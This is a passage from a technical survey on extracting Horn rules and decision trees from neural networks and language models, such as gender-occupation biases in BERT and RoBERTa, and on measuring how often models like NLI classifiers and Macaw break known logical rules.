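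A more informative experiment would include rules that the network is likely to break. The experimenters could proceed as follows:

1. Plant 30 short rules over 20 variables, with about four conditions each.
2. Withhold ten of the rules and label the training examples with the other 20. Forward chaining can confirm that the 20 do not entail any of the ten, since a network that obeyed them would then respect the withheld rule anyway.
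3. Train the network and run it on all 1,048,576 interpretations, which gives the exact number of violations of every rule.
4. Give all 30 rules to each checking method, allow each method the same number of network runs, and compare the violations it finds with the complete list.

The withheld rules should be easy to detect. A rule with four conditions and a consequent leaves 15 variables free, so 32,768 interpretations break it. If the network accepts half of them, 300 unrestricted random inputs have about a 99% chance of including at least one violation.

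The 20 rules used in training are a harder test, because the network may break them only occasionally. If it accepts ten of the 32,768 interpretations that break a given rule, 300 inputs sampled without restriction have about a 0.3% chance of including one of those ten. Sampling only interpretations that break the rule raises the chance to about 9%. Nobody has measured whether a learner that starts from the background rules would do better or worse than either method.

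The experimenters should repeat the procedure with many networks, since a single network may break only rules whose violations are easy to find. They could also use the liver data and withhold 20 of the patients' rules. With 204 variables, they could not list every violation. They also could not assume that the network breaks every withheld rule, because it may have learned from other patients' rules to reject similar inputs. A method that finds no violation of a withheld rule may therefore be right, so the experimenters should run the small version first.

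## Horn rules extracted from language models

A network trained on labels from Horn rules may end up close to a Horn formula, but a language model learns from ordinary text, so there is little reason to expect its answers to fit any set of Horn rules. Blum and colleagues therefore designed a learner that handles any formula. They also ran a modified version of the classic algorithm on four language models.

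### Rejections that no Horn rule can explain

In the previous section's example of a run that may never end, the network's formula consists of a → ⊥ and b ∨ c, over the variables a, b, c and d. The run may never end because of {d}, which the network rejects although it accepts {b, d} and {c, d}. If {d} breaks a Horn rule, the other two sets also contain the rule's antecedent. They share only d, so at least one of them lacks the rule's consequent and breaks the rule too. Any Horn rule that excludes {d} therefore also excludes something the network accepts.

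The same thing happens whenever a rejected interpretation is the intersection of accepted ones. In the example, the network accepts {b}, {c} and {b, c}, each with or without d. Intersecting these adds {} and {d}, giving eight interpretations, which are exactly those without a. The Horn envelope is therefore the single rule a → ⊥, and the condition b ∨ c is lost.

Algorithms that learn other kinds of rules have a similar problem. A well-known algorithm for learning automata (simple machines that read a sequence and accept or reject it) assumes that some automaton matches the teacher. Ozaki reports that this assumption failed when researchers used recurrent neural networks as the teacher.

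### A learner that recognises them

For each rejected interpretation e on its list, Blum and colleagues' learner takes all the stored accepted counterexamples that contain e and intersects them. There are three possible outcomes:

- No accepted counterexample contains e. The learner proposes the rule from e to ⊥.
- The intersection is larger than e. The learner proposes that e implies each of the extra variables, since the accepted counterexamples have refuted every other consequent.
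- The intersection is e itself. No Horn rule can exclude e, so the learner moves e to a separate list and adds a non-Horn rule, with e as the antecedent and all the variables outside e, joined by "or", as the consequent.

Only e breaks this non-Horn rule, so the rule excludes nothing else. The teacher can no longer return e as a counterexample, which stops the endless loop. In the example, a run could go as follows.

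| Counterexample | Network | Hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| {d} | rejects | d → ⊥ |
| {b, d} | accepts | d → b |
| {c, d} | accepts | d → a ∨ b ∨ c |
| {a} | rejects | d → a ∨ b ∨ c, a → ⊥ |

The learner then drops the non-Horn rule and outputs a → ⊥. This hypothesis still accepts {}, which the network rejects, but the answer to the equivalence query is yes because Blum and colleagues define it to be yes whenever the two envelopes match.

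A real network cannot answer that query, and a random batch may well contain {}. The learner then cannot tell whether {} points to a missing Horn rule until it has seen accepted interpretations whose intersection is {}. It treats each unexplained rejection as evidence for a Horn rule until accepted interpretations show otherwise.

### The cost of unexplained rejections

Let n be the number of variables, h the number of rules in the envelope, and k the number of rejected interpretations that no Horn rule can exclude. Blum and colleagues' proof shows that the learner makes at most

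(2n + 1)(h + k) equivalence queries and (n + 1)(h + k)² membership queries.

In the example, n = 4, h = 1 and k = 2, which gives limits of 27 and 45. If the network's formula is Horn, k is 0 and the limits are essentially those of the classic algorithm.

However, k can be very large even for a very simple formula. Suppose we add 20 variables that the formula does not mention. The network still rejects any interpretation that contains none of a, b and c. Each of these is the intersection of two accepted interpretations, one formed by adding b and the other by adding c. With 21 variables now free, k is 2²¹, or about two million.

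Blum and colleagues argue that small values of k matter in practice because real formulas tend to be short compared with the number of variables. In the example, the formula always has two clauses, yet k doubles with every variable added, so a short formula does not guarantee a small k. Blum and colleagues also quote Dechter and Pearl, who argued in 1992 that a Horn approximation is reasonable only if closing the accepted set under intersection enlarges it by a fraction of its size. In the example, the set grows by a third, however many variables there are. So the envelope can be a fair approximation of the network even when the limit on queries is exponential.

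These are upper limits, and a run may find a → ⊥ early because half of all interpretations contain a. But the learner would have no signal that it had finished. An eighth of all interpretations lack a, b and c, so random batches would keep producing disagreements, and each non-Horn rule removes only one disagreement.

The envelope can also be very large. Blum and colleagues cite a proof that its number of rules can grow exponentially with the number of accepted interpretations and variables.

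### As hard as learning any formula

A better algorithm is unlikely to remove the exponential worst case. Blum and colleagues prove that learning envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning formulas in conjunctive normal form (CNF). A CNF formula is a set of clauses, each with no limit on unnegated variables, and every propositional formula has an equivalent in CNF.

The proof uses duplicated variables. Suppose somebody had a fast envelope learner and wanted to learn an unknown CNF formula. They would give each variable a twin and run the envelope learner on the doubled set. A small program would sit between the learner and the teacher and translate the queries:

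1. If the learner asks about an interpretation in which some pair of twins is both true or both false, the program answers "no". Otherwise it deletes the twins and passes the question to the teacher.
2. If the learner proposes a hypothesis, the program turns each twin back into a negation and asks the teacher whether the result matches the formula. If the teacher returns a counterexample, the program adds the correct twins and passes it on.

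With twin variables, b ∨ c becomes the Horn clause not-b ∧ not-c → ⊥, so the envelope over the doubled variables includes it. Translating that envelope back gives a formula equivalent to the original. The fast envelope learner would therefore learn every CNF formula quickly.

No such learner is known, and there is evidence that none exists. Blum and colleagues cite a proof that membership queries do not help in learning CNF if certain functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as cryptographers generally believe. *Faster exact learning of k-term DNFs with membership and equivalence queries* (2025) studies an equivalent problem, obtained by exchanging "accept" and "reject", in which the target is a list of conjunctions joined by "or". The paper describes progress on this problem as quite limited, even when the list is fairly short. A method from 1992 takes time polynomial in the number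 of variables and in 2 to the power of the number of conjunctions, so it is practical only for short lists.

Horn rules are attractive partly because a program can learn them quickly, but duplicating variables to express negation can make them as hard to learn as general CNF formulas.

### Checking rules against an envelope

A finished envelope entails exactly the Horn rules that the network respects, so it is enough to check any Horn specification. It can miss other clauses that the network respects, such as b ∨ c in the example. The envelope there is a → ⊥, which is also the envelope of a network that accepts every assignment where a is false and so violates b ∨ c.

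The envelope can also help the checker find a violation, though the set that forward chaining produces may not itself be one. Suppose the background rules include d → b. Forward chaining from d with the rule a → ⊥ adds nothing to {d}. Since {d} does not contain b, the envelope does not entail d → b, so the network must violate that rule. The violation is {c, d} rather than {d}, which the network rejects.

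In general, forward chaining ends at an intersection of accepted interpretations. At least one of these must lack the rule's consequent, since otherwise the intersection would contain it. That interpretation violates the rule, and the obvious place to look for it is the learner's stored list of accepted counterexamples.

If a run stops before the envelope is complete, the stored examples are better evidence about the network than the rules are. The network accepted each example, so if one breaks a background rule, the network violates that rule. A rule in the unfinished hypothesis may be there only because no counterexample has been found yet, and a missing rule may be one the learner had not yet reached.

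### Pronouns from BERT and RoBERTa

Blum and colleagues' pronoun experiment used the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, language models from 2018 and 2019 that are tiny by current standards. Each membership query was a sentence such as "___ was born after 1970 in Africa and is a dancer." The 26 variables were five birth periods, nine continent values, ten occupations and two genders.

The choice of occupations made biased rules likely. Blum and colleagues started with 60 occupations that earlier work had found to be the most gender-biased for BERT-base. They filled the template with data about real people from Wikidata, an open database, and subtracted the probability of "She" from the probability of "He" in each sentence. They then picked ten occupations with a clear bias, so the experiment tests whether the learner recovers known biases as rules and cannot show how common such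 biases are.

The learner stopped after 50, 100 or 200 equivalence queries, and Blum and colleagues ran each setting ten times on each model. These are the average times for one run, in hours:

| Equivalence queries | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 200 | 12.0 | 12.9 | 15.0 | 15.7 |

With 200 equivalence queries, the learner found the same five rules in every run on every model:

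- nurse ∧ male → ⊥
- priest ∧ female → ⊥
- mathematician ∧ female → ⊥
- footballer ∧ female → ⊥
- banker ∧ female → ⊥

These rules match the biases that Blum and colleagues had measured with the probabilities.

Measuring average bias would have been enough to find those five. But the learner can also combine attributes, which the master's thesis *Investigating Biases in Rules Extracted from Language Models* gives as the aim of the approach. In all ten runs on BERT-large, for example, the learner extracted lawyer ∧ female → australia, meaning that the model chose "She" for a lawyer only if the sentence placed the birth in Australia.

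The two RoBERTa models produced opposite rules about singers born between 1951 and 1970. In eight of ten runs, the base model's rule was that such a singer is never female, and the large model's rule was that such a singer is never male. An average over all birth periods could hide a difference like this.

### Rules that come and go

The models did not change between runs, so any difference between runs comes from the learner. With 100 equivalence queries on BERT-base, the learner found each of seven rules in at least eight of the ten runs, or 66 times out of a possible 70. With 200 queries, it found all seven in every run. If BERT-base respects these rules, the 100-query runs missed them about 6% of the time.

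The learner can also report a rule that is probably false. In seven of ten runs with 100 queries on RoBERTa-large, it extracted singer ∧ male → before-1875. With 200 queries, this rule was no longer among those found at least seven times, but a narrower one about the years 1951 to 1970 was. The 100-query runs had probably not yet included a case where the model accepted a male singer from a later period. A checker who stopped at 100 queries would have thought the model followed the broader rule.

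Running every possible sentence through the models would have answered all these questions. There are 660 sentences, from 6 birth periods, 10 places and 11 occupations, with "unknown" counted as a value of each. The learner never needs any others, since its random descriptions have at most one value per attribute and intersecting two descriptions can only remove values. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, later queried the same four models and needed about 1.6 seconds per sentence for the base models and 3.2 for the large ones. At that speed, all 660 sentences would take about 18 minutes for a base model and 35 for a large one, compared with 12 to 16 hours for one run of the learner.

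The experiment was meant to demonstrate the method, and a small domain is reasonable for that. But the experiment gives no evidence that querying the model with a learner beats trying every input, because a learner is useful only when there are too many inputs to try.

### What the extracted rules depend on

Each rule describes the model's answers to one sentence pattern. Blum and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Samia Touileb, one of the group, that changing only the tense of a template can change the measured link between gender and occupation. So the rule nurse ∧ male → ⊥ might fail if the sentence began "___ worked as a nurse".

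One remedy is to treat the wording as another attribute, with one variable for each pattern. Ten patterns would give 6,600 sentences, which a base model would take about three hours to process. A rule that survived would hold for all ten patterns, but might not hold for every way of mentioning a nurse.

The extracted rules also depend on the table that converts variables into words. The paper's printed version gives one birth period as "between 1975 and 1925", where 1975 is presumably a typo for 1875. If the program used the same text, any rule about that period describes how the model responds to an impossible date range.

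Blum and colleagues also consider only "He" and "She" and assume that one of them dominates, although a language model spreads its probability over its whole vocabulary. The rule nurse ∧ male → ⊥ is equivalent to nurse → female only under that assumption. A model that wrote "They" for every nurse would satisfy both nurse ∧ male → ⊥ and nurse ∧ female → ⊥, and someone reading only the first rule would wrongly conclude that the model always calls nurses "She".

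Random sampling explains why the rules with more conditions tend to appear late. If every value of an attribute, including "unknown", is equally likely, about one random description in 33 is of a male nurse, but only one in 330 is of a male nurse born in Europe. The learner needs examples of the narrower group before it can find a rule about it. The limit on equivalence queries also removes any statistical guarantee. Ozaki and colleagues point out that the experiment could have had one if the learner had continued until a large enough batch showed no disagreement.

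### Decision trees with a guarantee

To get such a guarantee, Ozaki and colleagues used decision trees instead of Horn rules. A tree tests one feature at a time until it reaches an answer, and a large enough tree can represent any Boolean function, including b ∨ c. Trees are also easy to check. For each path that ends in "accept", the checker compares the feature values along the path with a background rule. If those values allow the rule's antecedent to be true and its consequent false, the tree accepts a case that the rule forbids.

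The experiment used the same template with eight occupations, including nurse, boxer and violinist, and without the "unknown" values. This gives 22 features and 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 sentences. The program, TREPAC, gives the language model a random sample of sentences and builds a tree by repeatedly adding the question that best separates the "He" sentences from the "She" sentences. It may stop once the tree gets at most r of the sampled sentences wrong.

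Standard sample-size formulas assume that the tree makes no mistakes on its sample. Ozaki and colleagues prove a version that allows r mistakes:

N ≥ (1/ε)·[ln(|H|·(r + 1)·ε^(1−r)/δ) + r] + r.

The symbols ε, δ and |H| mean the same as in the earlier formulas, and the paper takes |H| to be s²² for trees with s questions. With ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, a tree with ten questions and up to ten mistakes needs 409 random sentences.

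The 409 draws outnumber the 360 sentences that exist, but because draws can repeat, they cover only about 245 different sentences on average. Six of the sixteen settings in the experiment called for more than 360 draws. As with the Horn experiment, running every sentence once would have taken less computation and left no uncertainty.

Ozaki and colleagues did run every sentence to find out how good the trees really were. For the setting with 409 draws, the averages over ten runs were:

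| Model | Sentences the tree gets wrong (of 360) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 14.5 | 4.0% |
| BERT-large | 3.2 | 0.9% |
| RoBERTa-base | 20.2 | 5.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.8 | 2.7% |

The trees' error rates were much lower than the guaranteed maximum of 20%, which holds with 90% confidence. Querying the models took almost all the time, since building a tree took less than a millisecond.

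An overall guarantee of this kind is weak for checking a particular rule. An error rate of 20% allows a tree to be wrong about 72 sentences, and each occupation appears in only 45, so a tree could meet the guarantee and be wrong about every sentence that mentions a nurse. Even the 20 errors on RoBERTa-base would affect nearly half of the sentences about one occupation if they all concerned that occupation.

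The most common rule in the trees was nurse → female, with a frequency of 0.50, followed by industrialist → male (0.18), footballer → male (0.16) and boxer → male (0.12). The tree rules for nurses and footballers agree with the Horn experiment but are weaker claims. A tree allowed ten mistakes can contain nurse → female even if the model sometimes chooses "He" for a nurse, whereas a single such sentence refutes the Horn rule.

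### Larger language models

Nobody seems to have published a Horn envelope of a current large language model. *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models* (Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues, 2025) is the closest successor. It used four open models, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Mixtral. The target was an ontology, a formal description of how the terms of a field relate, written in EL. This language is a limited form of Horn logic that also allows relations, as in "a carnivore is an animal that eats some meat".

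The learner queries the model about rules directly, with questions such as "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" This resembles Frazier and Pitt's setting. It avoids classifying many cases, but it doesn't test whether the model's classifications follow the rules. A model may answer yes when asked whether every penguin is a bird and still accept a description of a penguin that is not a bird, so a check on a network's behaviour has to test the descriptions.

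Magnini and colleagues compared the learned ontologies with ones that human experts had written. Precision is the share of learned statements that follow from the experts' ontology, and recall is the share of the experts' statements that the learner found. The averages over five small ontologies and all the question formats were:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.29 | 0.71 |
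| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Mixtral (47 billion) | 0.55 | 0.61 |

Llama 3 had nearly perfect recall only because it answered yes far too often. When Magnini and colleagues ran the same learner with a program that always answered correctly, precision was 1.0 and recall was at least 0.79 on every ontology. Most of the errors in the table therefore come from the models' answers.

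Wording also affected the results: with a short instruction, questions in plain English gave an F1 score of 0.51 (a measure that combines precision and recall), while the same questions in a formal syntax gave 0.26. According to the slides of Magnini and colleagues, the learner made a modest number of membership queries, averaging between 278 and 896 depending on the model.

Some of the program's design choices would be harmful when checking a model. If the model answers "true" to several statements but "false" to one that follows from them, the program overrides the "false". It also keeps only the first answer to each question, so it doesn't record later contradictions, and it treats any answer other than "true" or "false" as "false". These choices make sense for building a usable ontology, but a check should record the contradictions, because they show that the model's answers do not consistently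 follow the rules extracted from it.

Other recent work extracts rules from language models without Horn learners. *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?* (2025) compares ways of recovering behaviours that researchers deliberately put into a model, so the results can be checked against a known answer, as in the liver-cancer test. According to the paper, methods for extracting general rules from a model's inputs and outputs are still uncommon, and most rely on trees.

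In *J-Miner*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) study small language models fine-tuned to classify text, for example as toxic or not. They translate the models' internal activity into words, treat each word as a true-or-false variable, and look for a simple rule over these variables that reproduces the model's decisions. Across six tasks with two possible answers, rules with one variable matched 76.7% of the decisions on average, and rules with 16 variables matched 88.8%.

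The extracted rules matched the classifiers' answers less often on examples that the classifiers got wrong, which are the most important cases for checking. On 281 such examples, they matched only 66.2% of the time. An expert would also struggle to compare the extracted rules with background rules, because their variables record activity inside the model rather than facts about the input. For example, the variable *amazing* can be true of a text that does not contain the word. A false value means only that the method did not detect the word, much as a variable is undecided when both of its twins are false.

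A language model can also write the rules. *From Prompts to Trees* (2026) has a model propose rules for classifying tables of data, then uses a statistical method to arrange them into a decision tree. The tree inherits the model's biases, and the paper suggests auditing such trees. Background rules would suit such an audit, because a checker can compare them with every path of the finished tree and get an exact answer. That answer would apply to the tree, which makes the decisions, but would not show whether the language model satisfies the background rules.

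## Counting how often trained models break given rules

The simplest way to check a trained model against rules that are already known is to run it on a large set of cases and count how often its answers break them. This does not require a learner. Researchers have done it for models that compare sentences, label road scenes and answer questions about animals. Their violation rates are hard to compare because the studies divide the number of violations by different totals.

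### Two measures of violation

*A Logic-Driven Framework for Consistency of Neural Models* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) defines two violation rates. The *global* violation rate is the share of all tested cases in which the model breaks at least one rule. The *conditional* violation rate is the same share taken only over cases in which at least one rule's antecedent holds according to the model's own answers.

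Suppose that three models label the same 10,000 animal photographs and the only rule is penguin → bird. With invented numbers, the two rates could look like this:

| Model | Photographs labelled *penguin* | Of these, not labelled *bird* | Global rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 40 | 0.4% | 40% |
| B | 2,000 | 80 | 0.8% | 4% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0% | undefined |

Model A's global rate is half of model B's, but its conditional rate is ten times as high. The global rate is the right one for estimating how many photographs will get inconsistent labels, and the conditional rate is the right one for judging whether a model treats penguins as birds. Model C's 0% is vacuous because it never uses the label *penguin*. Li and colleagues want both rates to be low, since a model can reduce its global rate just by making antecedents true less often.

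### Contradictions that hold in only one direction

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first entails the second, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. Logic restricts the answers whatever the sentences are about. For example, if "a man is asleep" contradicts "the man is running", the second sentence must also contradict the first.

Minervini and Riedel (2018), in *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge*, wrote down five such rules:

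- Every sentence entails itself.
- If x contradicts y, then y contradicts x.
- If x entails y, then y does not contradict x.
- If x is neutral towards y, then y does not contradict x.
- If x entails y and y entails z, then x entails z.

All five rules are Horn, because a negated conclusion can move into the antecedent. But their variables are the model's answers to different questions, so every rule except the first relates several runs of the model, as the two-copy rules for monotonicity do.

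Minervini and Riedel tested three neural networks (cBiLSTM, DAM and ESIM) against the first four rules, using the training sentences of SNLI, a standard dataset for the task. The table gives each network's accuracy and its conditional violation rate for each rule.

| | cBiLSTM | DAM | ESIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the SNLI test set | 81.0% | 86.3% | 87.3% |
| *Violations:* every sentence entails itself | 23.8% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
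| Contradiction is symmetric | 46.2% | 16.7% | 9.8% |
| Entailment excludes a reverse contradiction | 12.3% | 5.9% | 3.2% |
| Neutrality excludes a reverse contradiction | 18.9% | 16.3% | 10.1% |

The networks had trained on these sentence pairs in only one order, which was evidently not enough to make their answers for the reversed pairs consistent with their answers for the original pairs.

Li and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI and a similar dataset, MultiNLI, then tested it on 100,000 pairs of image captions. For the rule that contradiction is symmetric, they report a global violation rate of 18.1% and a conditional rate of 59.6%. They interpret the conditional rate to mean that when BERT predicts a contradiction in one direction, there is about a 60% chance that its answer in the other direction is inconsistent.

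Detailed counts from one of the runs give a lower rate than 60%. BERT predicted that the first caption contradicted the second in 18,679 pairs, and it gave a different answer for the reversed pair in 7,967 of these, or 43%. The 60% is a share of the 26,803 pairs for which BERT predicted a contradiction in at least one direction. For 16,091 of those, it predicted a contradiction in only one direction. Minervini and Riedel count a single direction, so 43% is the figure to compare with their 10% to 46%.

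Li and colleagues also tested four rules about three sentences, all of them Horn. The pooled conditional violation rate was 14.8%, but the rates for individual rules differed widely. In one run, BERT broke the rule "if x entails y and y contradicts z, then x contradicts z" in 49.6% of the cases where it applied. Two of the other rules had rates below 10% and applied much more often, so they dominated the pooled rate. A checker should therefore report each rule separately.

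### Searching for violations

A count uses existing sentences, but Minervini and Riedel also wrote a program that creates new ones to make the network break a rule. It scores each candidate by how much more probable the network makes the antecedent than the consequent. For the rule "if x contradicts y, then y contradicts x", a network that gives the antecedent a probability of 0.95 and the consequent 0.05 produces a score of 0.90. When the antecedent joins two conditions, the program uses the smaller of their probabilities.

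The program starts with sentences from the training data or from a language model. It looks for the small edits that raise the score most. An edit might change a word, delete a phrase or insert a phrase from another sentence. A language model filters out implausible sentences, because violations on gibberish are of little interest.

In one example, the program began with a sentence about a boy drinking from a fountain and the sentence "A male is getting a drink of water". It made a third sentence by changing "male" to "man". DAM then gave these answers:

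1. The sentence about the boy entails the one about a male.
2. The sentence about a male entails the one about a man.
3. The sentence about the boy does not entail the one about a man.

These answers break the fifth rule. The second answer is wrong, because a male who is drinking may be a boy. The violation shows that at least one of the three answers is wrong, but a person has to work out which.

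The number of examples a search finds depends on how long it runs and where it starts, so it is not a violation rate. A search that finds nothing shows only that the edits it tried on its starting sentences did not lead to a violation. Counts are similarly limited to the text they cover, so BERT's rates on image captions may not hold for legal contracts, and a count of zero on either would not rule out violations elsewhere.

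### Road scenes

Giunchiglia and colleagues ran six detectors on road videos for which they had written 243 requirements. Each detector gives every label a score, and a label counts as present if its score exceeds a threshold. At every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9, more than 90% of each detector's predictions broke at least one requirement. This is a global rate, meaning a share of all predictions.

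The figure gives little information about the 215 Horn rules, because it pools them with the 28 other requirements. A prediction with no labels satisfies every Horn rule and breaks exactly two of the others, that each box contain some road user or traffic light and that every road user have a location. The detectors' predictions also typically broke about two requirements in total.

The effect of the threshold also suggests that missing labels caused a large share of the violations. The share of predictions with a violation was lowest at a threshold of 0.1 and reached 99% at 0.9, where the detectors assign the fewest labels. Removing a label cannot break a mutual exclusion, and 214 of the 215 Horn rules are mutual exclusions. The increase must therefore come almost entirely from requirements that are not Horn rules.

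The detectors broke some Horn rules. At a threshold of 0.5, for example, each of the six labelled at least one traffic light both red and green. But a violation rate for the Horn rules alone would require a separate count, preferably one for each rule.

### Beliefs about animals and plants

Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021), in *BeliefBank*, tested Macaw, a language model trained to answer questions. They asked it whether simple statements about 85 animals and plants were true, such as "a poodle is a dog". The rules came from two public databases of general knowledge. There were 1,836 implications, such as dog → has-tail, and 388 mutual exclusions, such as dog ∧ bird → ⊥. All of these are Horn. (The paper's total of 2,612 counts each exclusion twice, once in each direction.)

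Macaw's answers broke 27.5% of the constraints whose antecedents they satisfied. This is also a conditional rate, but it counts constraints instead of cases, so a single wrong answer about poodles can add several violations.

Most of Macaw's errors were false positives. It accepted about 98% of the true statements, but only about 54% of the statements it accepted were true. For example, it accepted "a poodle is a bathroom". The exclusions help catch this kind of error. A model that answered yes to everything would satisfy every implication, since it would accept every consequent, but it would break every exclusion.

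### Agreement with expert ontologies

The same bias towards "yes" can make a model look consistent when the specification has no exclusions. *Actively Learning Ontologies from LLMs* (Magnini, Ozaki and Squarcialupi, 2024) tested five language models on five small ontologies about animals, cells, football, families and universities. The ontologies contain 67 statements in total, for example that one category is a subcategory of another, or 106 when everything that follows from them is included.

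The researchers first asked each model whether the 67 statements were true. They then asked about all 106 and counted logical inconsistencies, meaning statements that a model did not accept although they followed from others that it did. Finally, they asked about every possible pair of simple terms, including pairs that the ontology does not connect. Adding up the published counts for the five ontologies gives these totals:

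| Model | Statements accepted (of 67) | Logical inconsistencies (of 106) | Accuracy on all pairs of terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (7 billion parameters) | 40 | 4 | 57–87% |
| Mixtral (47 billion) | 42 | 0 | 57–89% |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 64 | 1 | 21–51% |
| Llama 2 (13 billion) | 63 | 6 | 44–73% |
| GPT-3.5 | 57 | 0 | 61–74% |

The smaller Llama 2 model accepted the most statements from the ontologies and had only one inconsistency, but it had the lowest accuracy on the full set of pairs. It accepted nearly every statement, including false ones, and these ontologies contain no exclusions that this would violate.

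In most cases, a statistical test found a correlation between the models' answers and the experts' ontologies. Ozaki cites this as evidence that the two are related, but a correlation is much weaker than a finding that the models respect the rules. Even for GPT-3.5, only 28% to 44% of the pairs it accepted were in the ontology, depending on the subject.

Llama 3 also answered yes far too often in the larger experiment of 2025. Magnini and colleagues noticed another source of false agreement there, which was that some models tended to answer "true" whenever a question was long, so they split questions with several conclusions into shorter ones where the logic allowed it. A background rule with ten conditions makes a long question, so a "true" may reflect the question's length more than its content.

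All these language models date from 2024 or earlier, so their rates are no guide to those of the far more capable models of late 2026. Repeating the counts on a current model would be inexpensive, because Kassner and colleagues' dataset has 12,525 labelled statements and each takes one short yes-or-no question. A new count should include exclusions as well as implications, and report how often each antecedent held.

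### Accurate models that break rules

If the rules are true of every case, a model's accuracy limits the global rate at which it breaks them. Breaking a rule about three answers requires at least one wrong answer, so a model that gets each of the three right 90% of the time can break the rule in at most 30% of cases.

The conditional rate has no such limit. If model A's only mistakes in the invented example are the 40 missing *bird* labels, it is 99.6% accurate on that label but still breaks penguin → bird in 40% of the cases where the rule applies. Even the limit on the global rate holds only for inputs like those in the accuracy test, and few accuracy tests include reversed sentence pairs.

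Li and colleagues found that an accurate model can still break rules often. When they trained BERT on all the labelled examples instead of 1% of them, its accuracy on SNLI rose from 79.7% to 90.1%. But its conditional violation rate for the rules about three sentences also rose, from 13.4% to 14.8%, and its rate for the symmetry of contradiction fell only from 71.7% to 59.6%.

Violations can also help find a model's errors. Minervini and Riedel took the 100 SNLI test pairs on which DAM broke the rules most clearly or came closest to breaking them, and added the same pairs in reverse. DAM's accuracy was 47% on this set, compared with 86% on the whole test set. They chose the pairs to be difficult, so the 47% is not typical of DAM. But they did not use the correct answers to select them, so a checker can look for likely errors in unlabelled data.

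A network's accuracy still gives some indication of how often it breaks rules. Among Minervini and Riedel's three networks, the most accurate had the lowest violation rate on three of the four rules. Among the road detectors, however, RCGRU detected events better than C2D but broke requirements in a larger share of its predictions.

### Training on the rules

One remedy for a model that breaks the rules too often is to train it on them. Li and colleagues added a penalty to BERT's training that grows when a rule's antecedent is more probable than its consequent. For the rule that contradiction is symmetric, the penalty grows with the difference between the model's predictions in the two directions. Neither penalty requires labels, so the training could include 100,000 unlabelled caption triples. They measured violations on a different 100,000.

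The violation rates fell on these new inputs. For symmetry, the global rate fell from 19.3% to 1.1% and the conditional rate from 59.7% to 25.5%. For the rules about three sentences, the global rate fell from 4.5% to 0.6% and the conditional rate from 15.2% to 4.2%. Accuracy on SNLI fell only from 90.3% to 90.2%.

Some of the improvement also carried over to text from another source. When Li and colleagues applied the symmetry penalty only to SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, the conditional rate on the unlabelled captions still fell to 28.1%.

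The figures for individual rules are less encouraging. These are from one run before and one run after training on the rules:

| Rule | Global rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|
| If x entails y and y entails z, x entails z | 0.7% → 0.2% | 16.0% → 15.1% |
| If x entails y and y contradicts z, x contradicts z | 1.8% → 0.2% | 49.6% → 46.5% |
| If x is neutral towards y and y entails z, x does not contradict z | 1.2% → 0.2% | 9.0% → 1.8% |
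| If x is neutral towards y and y contradicts z, x does not entail z | 1.0% → 0.1% | 9.3% → 4.8% |

The first two rules require a definite conclusion. Their conditional rates barely changed, but their global rates fell because their antecedents held less often. Dividing the global rate by the conditional rate shows that the antecedent of the second rule held in about 3.6% of triples before training and about 0.4% afterwards. When it held, BERT still broke the rule nearly half the time.

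A model can reduce the penalty for breaking a rule by making the consequent more probable or by making the antecedent less probable. After training, BERT labelled 84% of caption pairs neutral, up from 60%. Many of these changes may have been corrections, since randomly chosen captions are often unrelated, but checking the rules cannot show which were and which only made an antecedent less probable. Li and colleagues report that without labelled examples, the penalties can push every answer towards "neutral", which satisfies all their rules vacuously. Such a model would break Minervini and Riedel's rule that every sentence entails itself, because that rule's antecedent is always true.

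Minervini and Riedel trained their networks on violations that the search program found during training. ESIM then broke the rules much less often on the SNLI test set, and DAM's accuracy on the 100 difficult pairs and their reversals rose from 47% to 83%. Giunchiglia and colleagues trained the road detectors with three versions of a penalty based on the requirements. None significantly reduced the number of predictions that violated a requirement, although the best version usually made detection slightly more accurate.

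They therefore corrected the detectors' outputs as well. For each prediction that broke a requirement, a solver found a permitted set of labels close to the original, in at most about a thousandth of a second. Changing as few labels as possible made detection slightly worse for all six detectors, but prioritizing changes to labels that the detector tended to get wrong did not. The detector and solver together satisfy all the requirements on every input, though the network itself still breaks them as often as before.

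Kassner and colleagues corrected Macaw's answers in a similar way, with a solver that weighed the model's confidence in each answer against the rules. The violation rate fell from 27.5% to 4.0%, and the F1 score rose from 69% to 86%. Since answering "no" to everything would satisfy all the Horn rules, they also gave the solver non-Horn rules that run in the other direction, such as has-tail → dog ∨ cat ∨ …. These rules were less certain, but several together could outweigh a correct answer. For example, Macaw correctly answered that a rat is not a cat, but the solver reversed this because rats have tails and Macaw had answered that they catch mice.

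## Proofs by solver

Random sampling can find a violation but can't prove that none exists. A solver can, because it covers all the inputs at once instead of running the network on some of them. A SAT solver takes a list of clauses and either returns an assignment that satisfies them all or establishes that none exists. To check a rule, a checker writes clauses that describe the network, then adds clauses stating that the antecedent is true, the consequent is false and the network accepts. Any satisfying assignment is a violation, and if there is none, the network satisfies the rule on every interpretation.

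### Three neurons as clauses

Three threshold neurons are enough to build the penguin network from the first section. Each outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise:

h₁: 1.2·bird − 0.8·penguin ≥ −0.3

h₂: 0.9·bird − 0.6·flies ≥ −0.1

accept: 0.7·h₁ + 0.5·h₂ ≥ 1

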